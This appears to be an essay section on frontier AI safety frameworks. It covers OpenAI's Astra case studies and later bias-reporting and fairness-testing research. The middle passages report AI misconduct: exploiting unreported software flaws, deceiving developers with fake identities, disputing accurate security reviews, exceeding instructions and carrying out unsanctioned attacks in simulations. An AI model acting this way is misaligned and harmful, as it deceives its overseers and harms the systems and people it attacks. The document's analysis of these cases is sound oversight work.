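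The testers did more than complete a checklist. Astra got a perfect score on an existing test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the testers worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so they built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried the model on a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

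OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI decided the safeguards were sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training because of the Hugging Face break-in, although Astra wasn't involved. A company with no framework might have slowed down after such an embarrassing attack. But the framework at least required OpenAI to determine whether Astra was at the Critical level and to have stronger safeguards if it was.

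The delay held up training and evaluation jobs as well as new products. In its account of the incident, OpenAI reported that many of these jobs would remain paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the new rules had interrupted some safety research. This is the kind of displacement Karnofsky described, though OpenAI tried to limit it by giving that work priority.

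The second case is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which became public on 28 September. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to poor results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

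Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, because its annual developer event was the next day and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considers whether OpenAI was only seeking publicity, but notes that investors had recently reacted badly to talk of unsafe models. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have released the model with a reassuring system card.

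The decision clearly passes the decision test, but it is less clear that a framework caused it. Jackson attributes the decision to the test results, without identifying any rule that required it. OpenAI had introduced a formal check of this kind, an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before employees can use them. But the company still describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The decision may therefore have depended more on the judgement of a few senior people than on a threshold they had set in advance. If so, it shows that OpenAI took its tests seriously in September 2026, but not that it would have to do so under different managers.

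Even a test that changes decisions can be unreliable. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first Astra model, OpenAI called it its most aligned model so far. In tests designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, UK AISI published its own results for GPT-6 Astra. Jackson reports that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The two sets of tests differed, so both results may be correct. But a company that relied only on its own tests could have stopped one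 model and released another with similar faults.

Jackson mainly objects to OpenAI making these decisions alone, because competitors under the same commercial pressure may choose differently. The public also can't tell how often a bad result fails to stop a release, because cancelled launches make the news but outsiders may never hear that managers overruled a worrying test. However, tests that change nothing aren't necessarily a sham, since they may be working properly and finding no problems.

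Outside reviewers could collect some of the missing evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews because it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. By then, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning them. Reviewers who only ticked off each promise would be taking part in the kind of ritual Power described, but reviewers with access to internal messages could record a model's planned release date before each major test and its actual release date afterwards. Such records for ten models would be far more informative than one famous cancellation.

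### Has frontier work crowded out bias?

Better data support the opposite worry, that frontier work leaves too little attention for present harms. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with new models, along with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers' average score for reporting on bias fell from 1.0 in the third quarter of 2023 to 0.23 a year later, and was still only 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025.

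The timing fits the complaint fairly well, because the first frontier safety policies appeared in September 2023. But the score recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, while developers were still expanding their frontier tests. The averages also shift depending on which companies release models each quarter. For example, if five careful developers always score 2 and five careless ones always score 0, the average is 1 when each releases one model. If the careless ones release three each in the next quarter and the careful ones still release one, the average drops to 0.5, although no developer's score has changed.

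Comparing a company with its own past avoids this problem. Reporting at Meta, Google and Anthropic became less detailed over successive models. Meta described its bias tests well for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. It has also published little about its frontier testing for weapons risks, so crowding out alone doesn't easily explain why its bias reporting shrank.

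Comparing companies also suggests that frontier work doesn't generally displace work on bias. The developers that do the most frontier testing report more about bias than some that do less. Reuel and colleagues gave Google an average score of 2.0 on bias, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22. Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework, averaged 0.27, and Z.ai, which had described no tests for dangerous capabilities, averaged 0.29. Larger companies can probably do more of everything, so their frontier teams may still have taken resources from their bias teams. But the scores suggest that a developer that skips frontier testing won't automatically spend the time on fairness.

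The developers that Reuel and colleagues quote gave other explanations. One said that bias wasn't a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies avoided reporting on the environment because they didn't want to look bad. Several complained of a lack of good methods. Hate speech and other sensitive content received more consistent attention than any other subject, partly because companies fear for their reputations, so some present harms have lost out more than others. The interviews cover only ten people, though, and an employee may not know why a manager moved money from one team to another.

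All these scores measure what developers disclose, and Reuel and colleagues did not judge the quality of the tests. A company might test thoroughly for bias and publish nothing, perhaps to avoid a lawsuit, or write a detailed account of one easy test. Outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports. This gap is slightly overstated, because a study was unlikely to enter the sample unless it had evaluated something. Outside researchers can also fill only some of the gaps in disclosure. They can test a model for stereotypes, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used unless the developer discloses it.

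The shortage of good methods is a serious rival explanation. *Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) shows that the same model can pass or fail a fairness test depending on what the tester asks it to write. The researchers prompted a small Alibaba model to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. The model used stereotyped words more than 5% of the time for all four groups when it continued stories, but less than 5% of the time for every group when it wrote personnel memos. The hiring company could honestly report the memo result and never learn about the story result.

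More staff would not fix this unless they also agreed on which prompts to use. Vladimirova and colleagues want developers to publish the prompts, settings and scoring methods behind each fairness result, much as STREAM recommends for biological tests. Even so, fairness testing methods may be weak partly because the field's best testers moved to frontier risk. Checking that would require data on researchers' careers and on funding, which reports published with models don't contain.

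Frontier safeguards can also affect fairness directly, regardless of budget. According to research that Vladimirova and colleagues cite, the safety layers around language models refuse requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality or religion involved. A filter against chemical weapons might allow one student's question and block the same question from another who mentions a different nationality. Many fairness tests would miss this because they discard refusals. A developer already testing such a filter could check for this with little extra work by repeating its harmless questions with only the nationality changed.
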